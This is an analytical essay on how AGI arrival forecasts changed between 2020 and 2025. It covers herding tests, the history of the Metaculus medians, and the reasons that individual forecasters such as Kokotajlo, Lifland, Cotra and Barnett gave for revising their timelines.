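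### How economists look for herding

Financial analysts forecast the same companies' earnings every quarter and can see each other's forecasts, so economists have studied them closely. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati developed the best-known test for herding in *Who herds?* (2006). An analyst who privately expects earnings of $1.20 a share when the average published forecast is $1.00 might herd by publishing $1.10. The actual figure is as likely to be above $1.20 as below it, so it will be above $1.10 more than half the time.

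The test finds the share of forecasts above the average that proved too high, and the share of forecasts below the average that proved too low. The mean of the two shares, called *S*, should be 0.5 if analysts publish what they believe. Herding lowers *S*, while exaggerating one's differences from the crowd, or "anti-herding", raises it.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) explain in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States* that a surprise that affects everyone doesn't distort the result. In an unexpectedly good year, perhaps only 30% of the high forecasts are too high, but 70% of the low ones are too low, so *S* is still 0.5.

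Economists haven't settled whether financial analysts herd, even with decades of data. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that they overshoot the average in the direction of their private information. Pierdzioch and colleagues found the same in more than 20,000 forecasts of house building. But *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* used mergers between brokerage firms as a natural experiment and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd.

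The *S* test compares forecasts with what happened, so it can't yet be used on forecasts of AGI dates. AGI's arrival wouldn't help much, because it would provide only one outcome, and the test needs many separate outcomes for surprises to even out. Suppose the average forecast had been 2045 and AGI came in 2030. Every forecast later than 2045 would be too late, so one of the two shares would be 100% and *S* would be at least 0.5, however much people had copied each other.

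Some other tests don't need outcomes, because they check whether people who differ from the average later revise their forecasts towards it. These tests seem to find herding too easily. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied several tests to exchange-rate forecasts made between 1995 and 2024. A revision test indicated herding in 86% of cases when it used the current average and 44% when it used an older one. A test based on forecast errors indicated herding in about 18% of cases and anti-herding in about 31%.

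*Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) offers a reason for such conflicts. If forecasts differ mainly because of individual quirks or reporting errors, someone whose forecast is unusually high this month will probably give a lower one next month, moving towards the average even if she hasn't looked at it.

Forecasts of benchmark scores, like those in Steinhardt's contest, may be the best substitute, because they resolve within a year or so and there can be many of them. But a forecaster who predicts MATH scores independently might still take her AGI date from her friends.

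## Metaculus medians against release dates, 2020 to 2024

Metaculus has two questions on the arrival date of AGI, and their medians have been nearly 15 years apart. People often quote one of these dates without saying which question it comes from. The weak question, number 3479, requires an AI to pass tests that include the SAT exam and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general question, number 5121, includes assembling a model car.

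Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on April 12, 2022 that the Metaculus prediction for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. This was the weak question, because one reader described its four tasks as almost solved, a description that would not fit the general question's task of assembling a model Ferrari. Eight days later, a reply to Gaensbauer gave medians of 2032 for the weak question and 2045 for the general one. A comment under Leong's post also gave a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021, so these figures are for the weak question too.

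*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says forecasters put AGI 50 years away as recently as 2020. That figure comes from Metaculus's general question, and the review notes that the question's definition of AGI includes robotics. The question opened three months after GPT-3's release, so its record can't show how GPT-3 changed anyone's forecast.

*Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published by The Decoder soon after GPT-4's release, gives both medians and compares them with those of a year earlier. The earlier figures must date from just before the sharp fall of April 2022, because the weak median was already well below October 2042 by mid-April.

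People noted the medians down at irregular intervals, so many dates have a figure for only one question.

| Date | Weak question | General question | Releases since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | |
| Aug 2020 | 2032 | About 2070 at some point in 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Feb 8, 2021 | 2036 | | |
| Oct 2021 | 2047 | | |
| About Mar 2022 | Oct 2042 | Mid-2057 | Gopher |
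| Apr 12, 2022 | 2036 | | Chinchilla, PaLM |
| Apr 20, 2022 | Feb 2032 | 2045 | |
| Jun 19, 2022 | Jan 2029 | | Gato |
| Jul 2022 | Mar 2029 | Jun 2036 at one point | Minerva |
| Sep 2022 | | Jul 2043 at one point | |
| Oct 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| Dec 9, 2022 | Oct 2027 | | ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | GPT-4 |
| End of 2024 | | 2031 | o1, o3 |

### Down to 2032, then back up to 2047

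The weak AGI question opened four months before GPT-3's release, and its median fell from 2050 to 2032 by August 2020. Forecasters may well have been responding to GPT-3, but only about 20 people had made forecasts when the median was 2050. Under the weighting Metaculus now uses, the newest 5 of 20 forecasts have 54% of the total weight, so the 2050 median mostly reflected the opinions of a handful of people.

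Over the next 14 months, the median date for AGI moved 15 years further into the future. A median typically moves about a year later for every year that passes without AGI, so the passage of time explains only a year or two of this shift.

One reader of Leong's post wondered whether people had lengthened their timelines because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, then shortened them because PaLM seemed to be its equivalent. That would have been a reasonable reaction to signs of slower and then faster progress. But Gwern Branwen, commenting on a later post by Leong, remembered 2021 as full of important research supporting the scaling hypothesis. If he was right, that year's evidence should have kept the median steady or moved it earlier.

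The rise doesn't fit the social explanation well either. If short timelines were already spreading through the AI safety community in 2021, they had little effect on this question, although many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong.

Opinion probably changed less than the 15-year shift in the median suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the weak question's median as 2036, with a quarter of the probability before 2029 and a quarter after 2059. Each year from 2036 to 2059 therefore had only about 1 percentage point of probability, so shifting 12 points from before 2036 to after 2047 would have moved the median to 2047. Shifting 12 points the other way would have brought it forward by little more than three years, because each year between 2029 and 2036 had much more probability.

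### The fall of spring 2022

The weak median fell from October 2042 to January 2029 in about three months. Most of the drop came in two bursts, one after Chinchilla and PaLM and another around Gato.

Scott Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten during the first burst, called the drop in the median the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, but noted that the median had been at 2033 before, in 2020. He found it strange that results he considered no more exciting than several earlier ones had halved the forecast wait from 20 years to 10.

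However, fairly modest evidence can justify a ten-year fall in the median. A few weeks before April 20, forecasters on the weak question gave a 50% chance that the system would arrive before 2042. On April 20, their median was 2032 and their upper quartile was 2044, which implies about a 70% chance before 2042. To move from 50% to 70%, a forecaster needs evidence that is a little over twice as likely if the system will arrive before 2042 as if it won't. PaLM and Chinchilla together could reasonably have provided that much evidence, so the size of the fall alone doesn't show that forecasters panicked.

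It also isn't clear whose forecasts moved the median. The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's April post. One commenter on the post asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their dates or new ones with shorter timelines had joined. Another suspected that the papers, the alarm on LessWrong and Alexander's blog had drawn many people to the question, but couldn't tell whether the newcomers were responding thoughtfully or following one another.

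Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which makes this problem serious. If it used its current formula in 2022, the newest 70 of the 354 forecasts had about 87% of the total weight. If newcomers made all 70, they could have moved the median by ten years even if none of the original 284 forecasters had changed their minds. But a revised forecast also counts as new, so earlier forecasters may have made some of the 70.

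In April 2022, the median moved nine months earlier in less than a day, though no major AI result came out overnight. New Savanna's blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) recorded a median of November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on April 19, June 2032 at 4:42 p.m. and February 2032 early the next morning.

At least one forecaster, David Johnston, gave his reasons for updating on Gato, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). He had forecast 2034 on the weak question when the community forecast was 2042. He moved to 2026 after Gato, a single network that could play Atari games and also use language.

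Johnston had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. He thought researchers might never find the combination interesting, so AI could be far beyond the required level before any system met the criteria. Gato removed that doubt. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the Metaculus median should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

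Both could be right, because Gato may have been weak evidence about how close AGI was and still good evidence about when this particular question would resolve. Johnston's forecast was well ahead of the community's both before and after Gato, so he wasn't just following the community, though he said he tended to defer to it somewhat.

### Did the general median turn in December 2021?

A reader of Leong's March 2023 post plotted the history of the general question, and Gwern noticed that it formed an upside-down V. The median had drifted later throughout 2021, then suddenly reversed and moved sharply earlier through 2022 and into 2023. He thought the turn came around December 2021 and couldn't remember anything that would have caused it. If it had come in February 2022 or later, he could have pointed to Chinchilla, Gato, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Flamingo.

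One candidate is Gopher, which DeepMind announced on December 8. It scored 60% on MMLU, well above GPT-3's 44%. This result was directly relevant because MMLU is one of the general question's four tests.

Another reader suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. People had discussed the idea on Twitter earlier, but it began to attract wider attention around then. The paper that popularized the name came out in late January 2022, so it is a slightly late candidate unless forecasters had already seen the informal examples.

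Social influence could also explain the turning point in the Metaculus median. In November 2021, MIRI began publishing long conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. In early December, Yudkowsky published "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", which attacked Ajeya Cotra's method and argued that her date was probably too late. The essay is the more plausible influence, since Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano was mainly about how suddenly AI would transform the world. But Gopher came out within about a week of the essay, so even the exact date of the turning point wouldn't show whether forecasters were responding to the essay or the model.

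The reader who suggested chain-of-thought prompting also doubted that anyone could date the turn to a particular month. Some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than some made in late 2021. The Decoder's figures support this objection. They put the general median at mid-2057 about a year before the article, and it was 2045 on April 20. Much of the fall may therefore have happened in a few weeks that spring, when Gwern's better-known candidates came out.

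A sudden drop in April 2022 can look like a decline that began the previous autumn. Suppose the median had been flat since August 2020, dropped overnight at the start of April 2022 and stayed at its new level until March 2023. If a flat line joined to a sloping one is fitted to this data, the best fit bends in October 2021, about six months before the drop. The sloping line has to start early because it can't fall vertically.

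This doesn't completely resolve Gwern's puzzle, because the weak median also fell before PaLM, from 2047 in October 2021 to October 2042 by about March 2022. But a five-year change is no larger than this median's ordinary movements, so it doesn't need a special cause.

### The straight lines

The reader who plotted the general question also fitted a straight line to its median, which was getting 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, the median forecast on October 9, 2025 would be that AGI would arrive that day. An earlier fit, made before the reader downloaded the data again, had given 6.5 years per year and a date in June 2025.

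After Gwern suggested that the series had a break, the reader repeated the extrapolation using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. In those forecasts, the median moved 16 years earlier per year, and extending that trend put the arrival of AGI on October 31, 2023.

That date comes from dividing the time left until the median by the rate at which it shrinks. In March 2023 the median was about 10 years away. If the median moves 16 years earlier each year, the gap shrinks by 17 years per year, because a calendar year also passes. It therefore closes in 10/17 of a year, or about seven months.

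AGI had not arrived by either date, and in late October 2025 the general median was still more than seven years away. The longer fit already described the medians poorly when the reader made it. Its line passes through about 2040 in March 2023, when the actual median was around 2033.

Another reader warned that the choice of model can determine the conclusion in advance. This reader thought the community had made one very steep update in early 2022, and that the median had since been roughly flat or falling slowly, with a lot of noise. On that view, the next reading would be close to the last one. The same data therefore supported both a forecast of AGI within months and a forecast of no particular change in the median.

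Extending a line through past forecasts means assuming that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction and by the same amount. If they expected those surprises, they would already have changed their forecasts. They may update too slowly, in which case some of the trend will continue, but then the line measures how quickly people revise their opinions. It gives no information about the capabilities AI still lacks, which determine when AGI arrives.

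Metaculus users once tried to forecast their own site's forecast. A Metaculus question from July 2020 asked them to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give for the first AGI on July 1, 2022. It opened before the general question existed, so it must have been about the weak one. When it closed to new forecasts on April 26, 2022, the median answer from its 81 forecasters was May 2035, and they considered anything from May 2031 to October 2040 fairly likely. The correct answer was June 2030.

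The weak question's median was already January 2032 on April 21, so these forecasters were in effect predicting a partial rebound, but the date fell further. Some of them may have entered their answers long before and never updated them. Still, the result suggests that it wasn't obvious to people who followed these questions which way the median would move over the next few months.

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people were updating in an obviously predictable way, and wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of what the forecast would be in three years "would be saner". Answers to a two-year version of that question weren't much better. He also said that he hadn't changed his own view in response to news that had moved Metaculus. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had never submitted forecasts that could be scored against the site's, so no one could check whether he had really been ahead of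 it.

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT?

Most of the fall in the medians came before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, though anyone reading about it in spring 2023 might have assumed that those releases caused most of it. The Decoder attributed the fall to recent advances, especially in language models, and mentioned GPT-4 in particular.

| | About Mar 2022 | Oct 31, 2022 | Spring 2023 |
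|---|---|---|---|
| Weak median | Oct 2042 | 2028 | Jan 2026 |
| Years away | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| General median | Mid-2057 | 2040 | Oct 2031 |
| Years away | 35 | 18 | 9 |

The weak median moved about 17 years earlier in all, and about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. On December 9, nine days after the release, the median was October 2027. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) said that if ChatGPT had "moved the needle", it hadn't moved it by much. By spring 2023, the median had moved another 21 months earlier. There is no reading between December and GPT-4's release in March that would separate the slower effects of ChatGPT from those of GPT-4.

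The median on the general question fell by about 26 years, about 17 of them before ChatGPT's release and about 9 after. This split is less certain because the median varied widely in 2022. It was June 2036 at one point in July and July 2043 at one point in September. Using the July figure as the pre-release median puts about 80% of the fall before ChatGPT, while using the September figure puts only a little over half before it.

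Comparing the medians by how far away they were, as Alexander did, makes the later changes look more important. The general median halved from 35 years away to 18 before ChatGPT, then halved again to 9 afterwards. The weak median's distance fell by about 70% before ChatGPT, then by half afterwards. A date six years away can't move 14 years earlier, so counting in calendar years makes later evidence look weak. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably mattered more to these forecasters than the number of years suggests, but the medians had already moved much closer before either was released.

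The weak median fell fastest when DeepMind and Google published results that most of the public never heard about, not when ChatGPT made AI front-page news. This timing counts against the version of the social explanation in which public excitement drove the forecasts. It doesn't rule out herding within the AI safety community, whose members were discussing the results intensely that April.

The general median was October 2031 in spring 2023, and 80,000 Hours' figures imply that it was still around 2031 at the start of 2025, after o1 and o3. Forecasters were about a year and a half closer to the date and had not pushed it back, which suggests they had seen some further evidence of fast progress. In 2025 the median moved later again.

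### Other reasons for the medians to move

The number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 by spring 2023, so most of those who contributed to the median of January 2026 had not contributed to the earlier median of 2050. 80,000 Hours also thinks that Metaculus forecasters tend to be unusually interested in AI, so changes in who was forecasting could explain part of the fall.

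Some new forecasters probably worked against this. Metaculus users have complained that people often copy the published median, and newcomers who do that help keep it where it is. Forecasters who only copied the median could have made it look well supported, but it couldn't have fallen by 14 years unless others had first forecast earlier dates.

Old forecasts that nobody revised hardly affect the Metaculus median once enough people have made new ones. With 747 forecasters, the older half of the forecasts would have about 0.02% of the weight under the current formula. In *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander judged that Metaculus as a whole was probably not slow to update.

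But people can still be slow to enter opinions they already hold. Metaculus forecasters are nearly all unpaid, and one of them argued in 2022 that they pay more attention to questions in the news. Suppose someone decided in autumn 2021 that AGI would come sooner than she had thought, but didn't return to the site until people were talking about PaLM. Her new forecast would look like a reaction to PaLM. If many people did this, the record would show the change in opinion correctly but several months late, and the releases would look more influential than they were.

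Inconsistent medians suggest that forecasters neglected these questions. In March 2023, the median forecast was a little over two years away for weak AGI and about ten years away for general AI. On a third question, the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was only 42.6 months. A reader of Leong's post noticed that these forecasts together implied superintelligence would arrive years before general AI.

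The mismatch is too large to ignore, even though different people answered the three questions and medians needn't add up exactly. An EA Forum discussion, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, covers a similar mismatch from when the general median was 2038 and the weak median was 11 years earlier. One participant said people had already pointed it out at least twice, but forecasters still hadn't corrected it.

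Finally, forecasters may have changed how they read the questions. Someone who went by the words "general AI" might at first give a date for a machine that can do anything a person can. If she later read the weak question's narrow criteria, she could reasonably move her date much earlier without changing her mind about AGI. People discussed the criteria widely after Gato's release in 2022, so some of the fall in the median that followed may have come from forecasters reading the question properly for the first time.

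This explanation fits the general question less well, because anyone who read its criteria would have seen the model car requirement and had a reason to move their date later. Its median still fell by 26 years in about a year. The gap between the two questions' medians also shrank from nearly 15 years to under 6, with more than half of that change coming after October 2022. Better language models could have narrowed the gap by making MMLU and the programming test look easier, but they gave little evidence that a robot could build the car.

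## What individual forecasters said, when, and why they changed their minds

Metaculus records what its forecasters expect but rarely why. A few prominent people in the AI safety community have published dated estimates along with their reasons for changing them. They attribute the changes to results showing what AI could do, new arguments or forecasting models, or time spent with other people, though in some cases they can't remember the reason.

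### Daniel Kokotajlo

Most of the dates below come from Lifland's history for the AI Futures Project. The August 2020 estimate comes from a LessWrong thread.

| Date | Median | Milestone | Stated reason | Last major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | Human-machine intelligence parity | None given | Before GPT-2 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | HLMI | None given | GPT-2 |
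| Aug 2020 | Late 2034 | Human-level AGI | Scaling up existing methods might be enough | GPT-3 |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | Point of no return | None given | GPT-3 |
| Aug 2021 | 2029 | AGI | None given | GPT-3 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | AGI | No change | Gopher |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None given | ChatGPT |
| Nov 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | No change | GPT-4 |
| Jan 2025 | 2027 | AGI | No change | o3 |

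Lifland inferred each of the first two medians from a single probability. Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 when asked in 2018, and 40% in early 2020. That rise of 10 percentage points became a 20-year shift in the inferred median. To justify the rise, evidence would only have to be about 1.6 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. One of Cotra's friends has made the same point about disagreements between forecasters, which look more extreme as medians than as probabilities of AGI by a given year.

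Kokotajlo's next shift had happened by August 23, 2020, when he last edited his forecast in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*. He had posted a full distribution with a median in late 2034. The edit came three months after GPT-3 was released and almost a month before Cotra posted her report on LessWrong. He may have seen a draft of the report, but GPT-3 was clearly part of his reasoning.

Kokotajlo called his reasoning basically similar to that of Ethan Perez, an AI researcher. Perez thought there was a 25% chance that people would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing methods, most likely around 2029. The first step was a language model with human-level language ability, which he expected in about two and a half years, partly because a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 looked feasible. The next steps were to add vision and then the ability to act. He gave the three steps chances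 of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/4. Kokotajlo put the overall chance at 30%. He also thought that if TAI needed no more than a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, it would probably arrive within about five years.

So Kokotajlo was responding at least partly to a capability result. He said he hadn't changed his forecast much in light of other people's opinions, though he was open to giving them more weight. On November 5, 2020, he wrote in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. His colleagues had all seen GPT-3 and also talked to one another, so they could have been responding to the evidence or to each other's opinions.

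The 2030 figure from that November is Kokotajlo's median for the point of no return, not for AGI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he defined this point as the time when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen before any AI takes over, for example if AI propaganda divided the public so badly that people couldn't discuss the problem. He wrote in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* that the point of no return was reasonably likely to come several years before TAI, though it could also come several years after. A 2030 median for the point of no return is therefore compatible with a 2034 median for AGI, and his AGI timeline may not have changed between August and November.

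When he returned to the thread about a year later, he said his median had moved "a bit" earlier, to 2030. He had also lowered his probability for the years up to 2025, because he had learned how hard it was to scale up computing power, which would eventually require new chip factories. His median therefore probably took more than a year to move from about 2050 to about 2030, and most of that change came in the months around GPT-3's release.

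ChatGPT gave Kokotajlo little reason to change his forecast. More than a year before its release, he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a scenario in which companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. His median did move from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, and Lifland gives no reason except to mention that Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo wrote that he joined in early 2022, but Lifland's note puts it late in the year. Kokotajlo may have learned something inside the company or absorbed his new colleagues' views. He later said that things had gone mostly as he expected since he joined, which makes a big surprise less likely.

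His median then stayed at 2027 through GPT-4, o1 and o3, but that doesn't mean he ignored the news. As time passes without AGI, a forecaster who learns nothing new usually moves the median later. His stayed fixed for two years, so his expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half.

Around the end of 2022, Kokotajlo also said in advance what would count as evidence. A reader with much longer timelines doubted that AI agents would do anything useful on their own by 2024, while Kokotajlo expected them to manage simple errands such as buying a USB stick online. He conceded that he had probably exaggerated how quickly AI propaganda would change society. But he wrote that if 2026 looked roughly like his scenario, he would be saying that AGI was very near.

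### Eli Lifland

| Date | Median | Milestone | Stated reason | Last major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | TAI | Roughly shared Holden Karnofsky's estimate | GPT-3 |
| Jul 2022 | 2050 | TAI | Had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU | Minerva |
| Jan 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Forgets; probably fast progress such as GPT-4, perhaps Cotra's 2022 update | GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Forgets; partly time around people with shorter timelines | GPT-4 |
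| Dec 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Early results from a forecasting model, and better RE-Bench scores than expected | o1 or o3 |

Lifland's July 2022 change is the clearest case of a forecaster responding to evidence. He explained it within a month of Minerva's release, citing results that he and other forecasters had predicted wrongly. The change was also moderate, from a little over 10% for TAI by 2036 to about 20%.

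Before that, Lifland had discounted what people in the AI safety community said. He assumed the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon, so he considered their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. In 2022 he also noted that Yudkowsky and MIRI had heavily influenced the views of Cotra, Karnofsky and others at Open Philanthropy, so their opinions were partly dependent on each other. And most AI researchers, investors and members of the public weren't behaving as if transformative AI were close.

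A discount like this can let one capability result shift a forecast in two ways. Suppose a forecaster hears that the community's median is 2040 and adds 20 years to allow for selection. Then AI does much better on a mathematics test than he expected, and about as well as some people in the community had predicted. The result is evidence about AI and also evidence that these people are worth listening to. If he now adds only 10 years, his median moves from 2060 to 2050 before he considers what the result means for AGI. This is reasonable, but it leaves him more open to the community's influence, including any mistakes its members share.

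The change from 2050 to 2038 is his largest, and he isn't sure what caused it. Part of it may not be a change of mind, because his earlier estimates were for TAI and the later ones are for AGI, which he defines as AI that at least matches top human experts on nearly all cognitive tasks. Someone who expects a delay between such AI and its effects on the world will give an earlier date for AGI than for TAI.

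The only cause he names for moving to 2035 in mid-2024 is the people he was spending time with. His reasons in December were more specific. Early versions of a forecasting model he was helping to build gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering.

Over about three and a half years, his median moved 28 years earlier. He says he forgets why he made two of the changes, which together account for 15 of those 28 years.

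### Ajeya Cotra

In August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT, Cotra (2022) moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% (*Two year update on my personal AI timelines*). She calculated that everything she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She described the changes as gradual and said she wasn't reacting to any one event.

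She gave seven main reasons for the shorter timeline, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would be transformative enough | Rethinking |
| The first transformative models needn't learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Rethinking |
| Scaling up a GPT-style language model might be nearly sufficient | Rethinking |
| Profits from AI, and AI itself, could speed up research | Rethinking |
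| Deep learning had kept improving as models grew | AI results |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted | AI results |
| Computing power in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Correcting a mistake |

In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help build the more general ones. If AI developers would otherwise need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

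One reader objected that this assumes human labor is the main limit on AI research. The reader argued that the best results on MATH and MMLU had come from fairly simple methods and huge amounts of computing power, and that replacing researchers with AI wouldn't make the computers faster. So Cotra's most important reason was a disputed argument rather than something AI had done.

Her next reason also came from rethinking an assumption. She had expected that a transformative model would need to master unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training it to do so would be expensive because each training example might last as long as it takes a person to learn a difficult game. She still thought such training would be expensive and had seen little evidence of a cheaper way. But developers could train coding models on short tasks with plenty of existing data, and she now believed these models might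 transform AI research without being able to learn new skills quickly.

The continued success of scaling mattered less because she had mostly expected it. Her 2020 model gave an 80% chance that existing methods would work with a large but achievable amount of computing power. Raising this to 100% after two more good years would have increased her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to only about 19%. She also counted the surprising benchmark scores as a reason to shorten her timelines, but was very unsure how much they should matter.

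The correction to computing costs moves the date less than its size suggests. Effective compute in her model was already growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so a tenfold gain brings a training run forward by a little under two years.

Some results pushed Cotra's timeline later. Chinchilla had shown that a model of a given size needs much more training data than researchers had thought. Her forecast started from a model about as large as the human brain, so more data meant more computing power. One reader found this very odd, because anyone could still train models the old way, so a more efficient method should only bring AGI closer. Another replied that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. After Chinchilla, reaching a given level of performance takes less computing power, but training a model of a given size as efficiently as possible takes more. The same paper may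 therefore have lengthened Cotra's timeline while helping to shorten the ones on Metaculus that spring.

Her dates were also rough. Readers pointed out that 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 meant her probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year. Cotra replied that some slowdown made sense, because companies would find it hard to keep increasing their spending so quickly after some point in the 2040s or 50s. She also expected her numbers to shift if she thought about them more. A reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but objected that her figures only made sense if she was fairly sure this would happen around 2040.

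### Matthew Barnett

Barnett published *Updating my AI timelines* in early December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, but he said his views had been changing for several months. His new median for transformative AI (TAI) was 2047, and he thought the most likely year was around 2035. He didn't say what his earlier median had been. He defined TAI as world economic growth of over 30% in a year, or something equally significant, so his AGI timeline may have been much shorter.

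*Updating my AI timelines* lists six reasons he changed his forecast. The first was that language models could reason better than he had believed. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, which he trusted more than his intuition, and had thought more about AI speeding up its own development. He expected larger gains from scaling than before, and took more seriously the possibility that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. Finally, he now expected regulation to delay TAI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

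His remaining reason was that nearly everyone else was shortening their timelines, except people whose timelines were already short and a few holdouts such as the economist Robin Hanson. He thought this was good evidence even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Few forecasters have said so plainly that other people's opinions changed their own. This is a sensible reason for one person to have, but if others shortened their timelines for the same reason, they were all counting some of the same evidence more than once.

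Barnett attributed his surprise to his own ignorance rather than to new abilities in GPT-3.5, and his history supports this. One of his earlier forecasting models had predicted human-level language models by 2030, and he later thought he should have trusted it. So he had a reason to shorten his timeline before ChatGPT, but didn't do so until he had used the language models himself.

It is less clear that GPT-3.5 had no important new abilities. One reader had tested an earlier version on puzzles about cause and effect. In one, a slow policeman slips on spilled oil while chasing a fast thief, and the model wrongly concluded that the policeman would have caught the thief if there had been no oil. The reader said ChatGPT handled such questions well. Another reader later found that older versions and a newer one for developers all failed the policeman puzzle. But they all solved a second puzzle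 that the earlier version had failed in the first reader's test, so some of the apparent improvement may have been luck.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano

Yudkowsky has given too few numbers for anyone to trace changes in his timeline. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* cited his even-odds bet on 2030 as one of the few, but noted that he hadn't made it entirely seriously. In December 2021 he acknowledged that his behavior seemed to imply a median well before 2050. A year later, just after ChatGPT, he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long", by which he meant long enough that parents conceiving a child then might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten, in about 2028 or 2029.

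A reader estimated Yudkowsky's median date for AGI as 2029 by combining these remarks with his bets on Manifold, where he had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at up to 40%. The estimate is only a rough guess, because most of the remarks concern when AI might kill everyone rather than when AGI will arrive, and because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

In 2017, MIRI reported that its staff collectively gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035, but had moved somewhat towards earlier dates over the previous year or two. At least some of the community's timelines were therefore shortening well before GPT-3. MIRI doesn't seem to have published the individual estimates.

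A successful prediction about AI progress may be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. A LessWrong commenter wrote that two years of AI progress had gone much as people at OpenAI and DeepMind with short timelines expected, but added that Christiano and Cotra, whose timelines were about 30 years, had also expected it. Results that both groups predicted shouldn't make anyone switch from one timeline to the other.

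Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement, over how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it was more likely than Christiano did, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But one commenter reckoned that this was only one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. That is far from enough to settle when AGI will arrive.

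### How much the stated reasons can show

The table sorts the changes by the kind of reason each person gave, and shows how long afterwards they gave it.

| Change in median | Kind of reason | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2070 to 2050 | None given | |
| Kokotajlo, 2050 to 2034 | Capability result and argument | At the time |
| Kokotajlo, 2034 to about 2029 | None given | |
| Kokotajlo, 2029 to 2027 | None given | |
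| Lifland, 2060 to 2050 | Capability result | At the time |
| Lifland, 2050 to 2038 | Not recalled, probably capability results | Two years later |
| Lifland, 2038 to 2035 | Not recalled, partly other people | A year and a half later |
| Lifland, 2035 to 2032 | Forecasting model and capability result | A year later |
| Cotra, 2050 to 2040 | Mostly arguments, some capability results | At the time |
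| Barnett, to 2047 | Capability result, arguments and other people | At the time |

These forecasters were not mainly following the public excitement about ChatGPT. All of the shortening in Cotra's timeline came before ChatGPT, as did most of the shortening in Kokotajlo's and the first 10 years of it in Lifland's. Only Barnett named ChatGPT as a reason, and he said it had corrected a mistake.

But capability results alone explain only one of the ten changes. Arguments played a larger part than the usual story about AI progress suggests, especially for Cotra, who had already thought about the subject a great deal. People gave most of the vague reasons long after they changed their minds. Lifland could explain his July 2022 change because he wrote about it that month. By 2026 he might have forgotten the reasons, as he said he had for another change.

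People probably tend to remember respectable reasons for changing their minds. A forecaster who remembers changing their timelines in 2023, and knows that GPT-4 came out that year, can easily credit GPT-4 whether or not it was the reason. Admitting to the influence of friends is more embarrassing, so Lifland's and Barnett's admissions are stronger evidence of that influence than other forecasters' silence is evidence against it.

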